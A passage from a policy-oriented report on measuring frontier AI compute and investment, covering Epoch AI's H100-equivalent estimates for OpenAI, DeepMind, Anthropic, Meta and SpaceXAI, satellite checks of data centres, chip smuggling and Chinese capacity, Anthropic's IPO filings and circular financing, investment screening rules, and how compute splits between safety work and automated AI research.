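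Epoch AI estimates which chips OpenAI added each year rather than using a fixed ratio. OpenAI mostly rents chips under long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years. The mix of new chips presumably resembles what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the installation delay. Epoch AI splits each year's added power among chip models in proportion to the power that Nvidia's sales of each would draw, then converts each share into a number of chips and then into H100-equivalents.

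The calculation also depends on whether OpenAI meant IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or total site power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a ratio of total site power to IT power of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. If the 1.9 GW was total site power at a ratio of 1.4, OpenAI had only about 1.36 GW for computing, and the estimate would fall to around 1.25 million. The group gives this reading a 10% chance, partly because it would make OpenAI's fleet surprisingly small.

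Spending provides a separate check. Dividing a developer's yearly rate of spending by the hourly price of an H100-equivalent, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number it can rent. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, which pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour. For OpenAI, the same method gives 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power estimate. The group trusts the power estimates more because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on a particular date, whereas yearly spending is a poor guide to the rate on 31 December.

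### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power estimate in an OpenAI memo |
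| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centres |

OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain relative to their size, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips.

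Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute relies on several guesses. It starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that business customers' use of DeepMind's models takes up 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Together these make up 46% of the running compute, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Only the half-and-half split comes from Google. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute, which would leave little of the non-cloud half for consumer products and advertising.

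Meta's case is similar. The group assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about half of the 1.72 million H100-equivalents that Meta was running, plus about 91,000 that it rented. The other half goes mainly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Any share between a third and four-fifths fits the evidence.

The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, so the group allows for a larger error. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's share of Trainium2 chips, which probably accounted for about half of its power and provide fewer H100-equivalents per watt than its other chips. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

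Spending fits the memo less well. Anthropic reportedly paid 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025, but the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. Project Rainier, a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, supports the memo's higher figure, since it held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

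SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate, since most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis. The group's documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly above the figure in the September announcement, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of an expansion was already running by the end of the year.

The group has not published a full set of estimates for 2026, but some changes are clear. SpaceX's two Memphis sites have grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The deal with Anthropic left about 1.1 million of these for SpaceXAI in mid-2026, and Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October. Anthropic gained at least 280,000 from SpaceX and about 200,000 at Project Rainier in the first half of the year, together equal to 40% of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute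 to about $50 billion.

### Rented and resold capacity

These deals show why a count needs a clear rule for rented chips. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Adding the chips Google buys to the chips it rents from others would include chips its competitors use. Epoch AI therefore subtracts what a parent company rents out and adds what a developer rents in, so that each chip counts once, for whoever uses it. "Uses" here means "has available", because outsiders cannot see how many rented chips, if any, a developer leaves idle.

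Computing is harder to assign to an AI company when cloud companies resell its models. Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the computing behind its sales and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts that computing as Anthropic's. It was probably about 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind Microsoft's sales and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%, to nearly 2.2 million.

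Whether to include the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models depends on what the count is for. A regulator who wants to know how large a model OpenAI could train should leave them out, because OpenAI cannot move them to research, while one who wants to know how widely people use OpenAI's models should include them. The published figures mix the two approaches, which makes Anthropic look a little larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both companies were counted the same way.

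### How much compute the frontier developers use

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, that is 38% of the world's working stock, which is consistent with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of less than half.

If the delay is six months, only about 12 million chips were working, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also mean Google and Meta had fewer chips running. If each company had the lowest share of chips working that the group considers plausible, the five developers' total would fall to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The claim therefore still holds with a long delay, but only narrowly.

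The five companies' share of the world's AI chips is probably rising, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. For now, a rule that covered only these five would leave out more than half of the chips, some of which belong to companies that could train a capable model.

### What outsiders can see from the ground and from orbit

Data centres are large and hot, so analysts can check company figures against physical evidence. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then studies the images alongside building permits and company disclosures. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates power from the cooling equipment, which often sits on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count the cooling units and fans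 and measure the fans' diameter to estimate how much heat the site can remove.

The group's researchers told TechSpot that this method's result can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. The method can still reveal a large exaggeration. In January 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis supposedly had 1 GW of capacity, but satellite images suggested that it had only about 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware.

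By June, several kinds of evidence about the same site's power capacity roughly agreed. SpaceX's share-offering prospectus described an expansion that would bring the site to at least 830 MW, and the visible cooling could support about 850 MW. Epoch AI calculated that the gas turbines and other power sources could supply about 900 MW. This agreement is much stronger evidence than any single figure, because a company that overstated its chip count would also have to install cooling and turbines it did not need.

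Satellite images are less useful for finding out who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska data centre with about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It draws on regulatory filings as well as images, but still marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

Rules on energy reporting could replace some of this estimation. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183), which Representative Don Beyer introduced in June with Representative Nanette Barragán, would cover AI facilities with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential business information. A 2024 version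 of the bill would have made reporting voluntary.

If the 50 MW refers to a whole site whose total power is 1.4 times its IT power, it corresponds to about 33,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 2025 efficiency. That is less than 2% of OpenAI's capacity, so the law would cover far more than the flagship campuses. A connected group of buildings would count as one facility, so an operator could not avoid the law by building several small halls.

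The bill has weaknesses as a source of data on AI. The agency could fine an operator only if a report was more than six months late, and the bill sets no amount for the fine and provides no extra money to process the reports. A report on environmental impacts also might not reveal which developer rents the chips or what it does with them. As of late November 2026 the bill had not become law, though its chances improved when the Democrats won the House. Another bill, on who pays for upgrades to the electricity grid, uses a threshold of 100 MW. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats then blocked it.

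### Diverted chips

Chips that reach China in breach of US export controls do not appear in official sales to Chinese companies. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

The group estimated this figure in two ways. On the supply side, it collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It then lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

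The detection rate matters most and is the hardest input to check. The group assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Known cases would be most of the total at 80%, but at 10% nine chips would go undetected for each known one. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the group bases its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

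Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's records of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000-chip gap accounts for more than a third of the H100-equivalents in the group's list of allegations. But an unexplained gap does not establish that the chips were smuggled to China, and the group's calculation allows for the possibility that none were.

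*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. This is an administrative decision that the department can make without proving a crime in court.

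Customs records can provide evidence of possible chip smuggling even when no smugglers are caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap of about $3 billion as consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is supporting evidence and not a measure of how many chips were smuggled.

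Counting export licences as deliveries, by contrast, can greatly overstate China's capacity. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped.

### Chinese capacity

China is the largest gap in the public estimates. The September 2026 release covers only US developers, which the group attributes more to its familiarity with the US industry than to its priorities. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the group's data on AI clusters, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

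Single sites are easier to measure than the whole country. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images to reconstruct the growth of a campus that Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. To judge whether a building was operating, analysts looked for details such as cars parked at the entrance and blurred colours over the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans are turning. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with about 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2.

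Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, gives the figures behind the estimate. Four buildings, including one not yet running, had cooling for 286 MW. The site's substation could supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW, so the cooling estimate was at least plausible. Epoch AI then lowered its power estimate because only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly in use, and inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. It arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

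Horinger also shows that the ratio of power to computing capacity varies between sites. It needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Applying OpenAI's ratio to Horinger's 170 MW would give about 156,000 H100-equivalents, almost double the estimate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, which is larger than Horinger and which ByteDance may use, at about 123,000 H100-equivalents.

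Estimates of China's total AI compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies, or just over 1 million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that, with both included, China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud companies. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study.

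An attempt to check such totals from the demand side shows how uncertain they are. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how a colleague, without knowing that result, estimated the compute that China's chatbots, recommendation systems and other uses require. The minimum was about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which rose to 2.8 million when the colleague assumed that only 20% of installed chips were working at any moment.

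The agreement is weaker than it looks because the analyst considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips at work. A 10% share would give a total of 5.6 million, and a 30% share would give 1.9 million.

The Institute for Progress expects China's rented capacity abroad to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would make it a larger part of the problem. The chips may have been sold legally and may never enter China, so neither customs records nor satellite images would reveal their Chinese users. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule intended to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips this way. Enforcing it will depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

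## What financial records show about AI investment

Most estimates of chip sales start from company accounts, and for many AI companies, financial figures are the only ones outsiders get regularly. Accountants classify spending by when a company pays and how long a purchase lasts, because investors want to know whether the business can make a profit and repay its debts. The same chips can therefore appear as an asset in one company's accounts and as rent, or a commitment to pay rent later, in another's.

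### Assets, expenses and promises

Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. It reports $10 billion of capital expenditure in the year of purchase, then deducts $2 billion a year from its profit. A developer that rents the chips reports the rent as an expense, so the two companies' figures overlap.

Capital expenditure is a good guide to how fast companies are building, but it understates how fast capacity grows, because newer chips do more calculation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers spent about 70% more in 2025 than in 2024, while the AI compute installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. The spending total also includes buildings and ordinary servers, and it doesn't show who will use the chips.

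Research and development expense is more informative about how AI investment is used, because it excludes the cost of serving paying customers. At Anthropic, it is mostly compute for training, research and internal use of its models. But companies rarely break the expense down by project, and a law that sets a threshold based on AI development spending has to define that spending itself.

Cloud contracts and purchase commitments cover spending years into the future. Companies often announce them as "up to" some amount, and the final amount can depend on whether the supplier delivers on time or the customer cancels.

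A funding round shows how much a company has raised, which can be far more than it has spent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Some funding is also conditional. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), Amazon's quarterly report lists a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

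Bond issues disclose the amount borrowed, the interest and the repayment date. They are weak evidence of how the money is spent, because large companies commonly borrow for "general corporate purposes", which can cover almost anything.

### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The filings give this picture of the year so far:

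| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives two numbers from the filings, a compute total of $8.95 billion for the first two quarters and a 64% rise from the first to the second. The compute figures for each quarter are calculated from those numbers.

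Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts. That compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed.

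Because short-term compute is expensive, growth in spending is a poor measure of growth in capacity. As a hypothetical example, if short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under a long contract, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the $5 billion would have bought what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract. Anthropic's usable compute would then have grown by about 48%, while its bill grew by 77%.

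The net loss is even less useful to a tracker. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of the nine-month loss, $94.3 billion involved no spending and came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these lenders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

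### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. About $447.5 billion is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

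These dates are a better guide to the pace of spending than the headline total. Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter, and the next 12 months' payments are roughly 1.8 times that. After those 12 months, existing commitments average about $120 billion a year until late 2030, or three times the third-quarter rate, not counting any new deals.

The total may be too low or too high as a forecast. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Most of that would go on Google's chips. The total may be too high because Anthropic could end its agreement with SpaceX's AI unit early. That agreement runs into 2029 and is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in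 January and March 2027. If Anthropic cancelled as early as possible, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December 2026 to June 2027, at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. Its contracts with Google and Amazon are much firmer because they require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

Outsiders had little chance of working out the total, because every figure in the October prospectus's table of contractual obligations was blank. Tom's Hardware added up the deals that Anthropic named and reached between $782 billion and $807 billion. But that sum included $145 billion to $170 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Without them, the named deals came to about $637 billion. The remaining $258 billion of Anthropic's total must consist of deals that the prospectus did not describe, deals that Anthropic signed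 or enlarged later, and differences in how the two sums value leases.

### What the filings leave out

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure, identify two gaps in Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic sells 44% of its services, by revenue, through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but does not disclose how much it earns through or pays to each company. As of early November, it also had not filed its compute contracts, though SEC rules require a company to disclose contracts on which it substantially depends.

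The other gap is in physical quantities. Anthropic does not report how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, how much is in use, or how many tokens its models process for customers. Anthropic bills most usage by the token, a small piece of text or other data. Strauss and O'Reilly want frontier developers to report their output, average prices and average production costs under common definitions, as oil and gas producers already must.

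Their proposal is for investors, but it would also help others who track AI investment. With token volumes and an estimate of the computation per token, an analyst could calculate how much compute serves customers. The remaining compute would still lump together training, research and internal use.

Anthropic's accounts do not list safety spending separately. Their main categories are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. A program that screens customers' requests for misuse could reasonably fall under cost of revenue, while interpretability research and the training of a more capable model would both fall under research and development. Readers therefore cannot use the accounts to calculate the share spent on safety, even under a strict definition of safety.

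Anthropic's accounts will also become harder to compare over time because it is changing how it obtains compute. Until recently it mainly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of TPU capacity under five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment. Under a finance lease, for example, a company records the equipment as an asset, spreads the cost over the lease, and reports the interest separately from its operating result. Anthropic's operating profit could therefore improve even if it paid the same amount for the same compute.

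### Developers without accounts of their own

OpenAI is still private, and Tom's Hardware reports that it filed for a listing confidentially and will not sell shares in 2026. Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, testimony and the accounts of its investors. For example, the $50 billion figure for OpenAI's 2026 compute spending comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman.

Investors' accounts can give a rough estimate of a private company's losses. In late 2025, Microsoft said that OpenAI's losses had reduced Microsoft's quarterly net income by $3.1 billion, and NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* put Microsoft's stake at 27%. If Microsoft applied that percentage to OpenAI's loss, OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter. The estimate ignores tax, and the loss includes salaries and accounting charges as well as compute.

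Amazon, by contrast, recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its stake in Anthropic in the same earnings season, because a funding round had raised Anthropic's valuation. Neither this gain nor Microsoft's share of an AI developer's losses measures AI spending.

A company's contracts can also become public through the other party's filings. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and its prospectus disclosed its compute agreement with Anthropic months before Anthropic published accounts. The filings of a private developer's landlords, suppliers and shareholders are therefore worth reading.

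Spending on frontier AI is harder to isolate at Google and Meta than at standalone developers, private or listed, because it is included in the accounts of very large, profitable companies. Alphabet could double Google DeepMind's research compute by taking it from another division without changing its total capital expenditure.

### One investment, three announcements

Money in the AI industry often moves in a circle. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer, which pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing, and the cloud company then spends the money on chips from the same chipmaker.

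| Transaction | Amount ($ billion) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys shares in the developer | 10 | Developer's funding round |
| Developer rents computing capacity | 10 | Developer's expenses and cloud company's revenue |
| Cloud company buys chips | 10 | Cloud company's capital expenditure and chipmaker's revenue |

The three announcements total $30 billion, but the new capacity is worth at most $10 billion. At $40,000 a chip, $10 billion would buy 250,000 chips, while $30 billion would buy 750,000. The real number would probably be lower than 250,000, because the cloud company also has to pay for buildings and electricity. If it spent only $6 billion on chips, the announcements would total $26 billion for 150,000 chips. If it had planned to buy those chips anyway, the investment would have added no capacity.

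An analyst can avoid the error by counting only one of the transactions in the circle. Chip purchases are best for measuring new capacity, and the developer's payments are best for working out who uses it. A financial supervisor has good reason to look at all three, since each exposes somebody to a loss.

Anthropic's listing included a transaction of this kind. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or supply computing capacity that Anthropic uses, bought shares alongside the public sale for a total of $26 billion. That is only about 3% of Anthropic's commitments, so most of the money for its compute will have to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

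Borrowing through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies created to hold particular assets and debts, also makes the same sum appear more than once in financial records. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of this kind, worth roughly $36 billion, for TPUs that Anthropic would lease. A careless tracker could count these TPUs three times, as the vehicle's debt, the chip supplier's sales and Anthropic's lease commitments.

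Circular financing, in which a chipmaker invests in a developer that buys its chips, is not necessarily improper. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, the chips are real, and the developer may earn enough to pay for them. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses on both its investment and its chip sales.

### The Bank of England's warning

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI companies were raising money in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways. The Bank thinks the resulting links between companies and markets make stress in one area more likely to spread to others.

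The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the UK government. The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this estimate includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler along with the usual five.

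The $4 trillion is neither a loss nor a measure of chips. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to it could count the same hardware twice, because Amazon may have committed to buy chips that Anthropic has committed to rent.

Circular deals make estimates of AI investment too high, because analysts add up several payments for the same chips, while opaque deals make them too low. A hyperscaler, for example, may guarantee a special-purpose vehicle's debt without recording that debt as its own. SpaceX also borrowed outside its main accounts in November, in a $32 billion debt deal to fund access to chips. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) lists the deal among transactions designed to protect companies' credit ratings. Nobody has published an estimate of which error is larger.

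### Outbound-investment screening

Governments can also create financial data by requiring investors to report certain deals. Since 2 January 2025, US Treasury rules have covered American investors who put money into companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. The investor must make reasonable inquiries and work out whether the rules ban the deal or merely require a notification. For AI, either the model's training compute or its end use can trigger the rules:

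| Test | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investor may not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| End use | Designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Designed only for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it by the developer |

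Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about how much of a chip's peak speed a developer achieves, 39 H100s could pass the notification threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching the level where the compute ban starts would take about 3,900 H100s over the same period.

An investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal and report the deal's value and any known end uses and end users. Screening is therefore one of the few sources of financial data that cover purpose. But the quality of this information depends on the investor's inquiries, and a Chinese developer that wants American money has little reason to disclose a military customer.

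The rules leave large gaps in the data. They exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares and do not cover money from Chinese or European investors. They also do not cover what a Chinese company spends on renting chips abroad, because it is buying a service. The Treasury generally keeps notifications confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents independent analysts from using them.

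In December 2025 Congress wrote the screening of outbound investment into law, extended it to other countries including Russia and Iran, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue matching regulations. The broader programme should produce more data, though American investors who find the inquiries costly may avoid the affected sectors.

### Public and defence money

Public bodies sometimes state the purpose of their spending more clearly than companies do. In July 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. An analyst can record this as safety-relevant spending with some confidence, although the sum does not show what the research achieved.

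Defence contracts usually state a broad purpose. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national-security tasks, which could include anything from summarising documents to planning attacks. The $200 million ceiling does not show how much the department eventually spent.

Private investors have followed governments into this market. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, driven by large funding rounds for AI and drone companies. By one estimate, defence start-ups in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October, more than double the total for 2024.

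How much of this counts as AI investment, and how much of that is harmful, depends on definitions. Bego calls "dual-use" a somewhat ill-defined term and applies it to a spectrum, from commercial cloud services that also support military systems to targeting systems for drones and missiles. Even the targeting systems might help an oil company monitor remote installations. Counting only weapons would miss the language models that armies adapt for intelligence analysis, while counting every supplier to an army would include most of the cloud industry. Some readers would also reject the label "harmful" for weapons that help a country defend itself.

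Secret budgets are harder to track because there may be no public record to classify. The US government publishes the annual total for its National Intelligence Program but not how it divides the money among projects. An intelligence agency could therefore pay for a model that finds flaws in foreign computer networks without the purchase being identifiable in public accounts. The supplier's revenue might rise, but investors would see only the larger total.

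### Scale and pace, but not purpose

Financial records are good evidence of the scale and pace of AI investment. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, and its compute use grew rapidly even after a generous allowance for higher prices. Its commitments suggest it expects the growth to continue for years. A regulator could reasonably use such figures to decide which companies to question and how soon.

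Financial records may not show when a company changes what it uses compute for. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic generally records the cost of contracted capacity as it becomes available, so such a delay need not reduce its compute costs, whether the chips do other work or sit idle. Moving $1 billion of compute from automated AI research to safety research would also be hard to detect, since both count as research and development.

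The text of a filing can reveal more about the purpose of spending than the figures. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The disclosure is useful to anyone worried about automated research, and a company has legal reasons not to mislead investors about its plans. But Anthropic gives no budget for the plan, so investors and regulators can't tell how much of the $9.9 billion went towards automated AI research.

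## What developers use their compute for, and how much goes to safety research

Anthropic's accounts combine safety research and automated AI research in one line, but its computing records could separate them. Chan and colleagues think frontier developers already track their compute closely, because they have to control costs and reserve chips for large training runs months ahead. Agreeing on categories that would make companies' figures comparable is harder.

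### The categories a breakdown needs

Chan and colleagues would divide a developer's compute among pre-training, mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training), post-training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and external deployment. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves.

Safety work is not on this list, and it would not fit neatly beside the other entries, because it happens at nearly every stage. A safety team runs experiments, post-training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring programs use inference to watch other programs. A breakdown that is meant to show safety's share therefore needs two labels for each job, one for the activity and one for the purpose. An invented developer might report this:

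| Activity | Share of all compute (%) | Part that is safety work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 | 0 |
| Post-training | 14 | 1 |
| Experiments | 18 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 1.5 |
| Internal inference | 15 | 1.5 |
| External inference | 30 | 1 |
| Idle | 5 | 0 |

Safety work takes 7% of this developer's compute. If the developer leaves customers and idle chips out of the total, safety takes 6 of the remaining 65 percentage points, or about 9%.

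The boundaries between activities are not fixed either. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards the good attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, even though it is part of training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a regular public report on compute that would count these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. Under their rule, the invented developer's internal inference would rise from 15% to between 18% and 32% of its compute, depending on how much of its post-training consists of such attempts.

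Dean and Larsen also separate the customer traffic that a developer later uses for training, since that compute both serves customers and contributes to training. In their illustrative report, this traffic takes 2% of compute. Other customer traffic takes 19%, capabilities research 64%, research with little effect on capabilities 4%, classifiers that catch misuse 4%, and idle chips 7%.

### Internal inference and automated research

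Chan and colleagues propose tracking how developers distribute compute mainly to measure how far AI systems are automating AI research. Internal inference should grow as AI systems take over more of the coding and planning. But a company that doubles in size will probably use more compute for everything, so they suggest comparing internal with external inference.

Suppose the invented developer's internal inference doubles from 15 units to 30 while its external inference rises from 30 to 36. The ratio of internal to external inference rises from 0.5 to 0.83, which growth in the customer business cannot explain. Automated research is a likely cause, but the ratio would also rise if the developer lost customers or needed less compute to serve them.

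Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). To measure their contribution, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude models judge how much of each task AI had done, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

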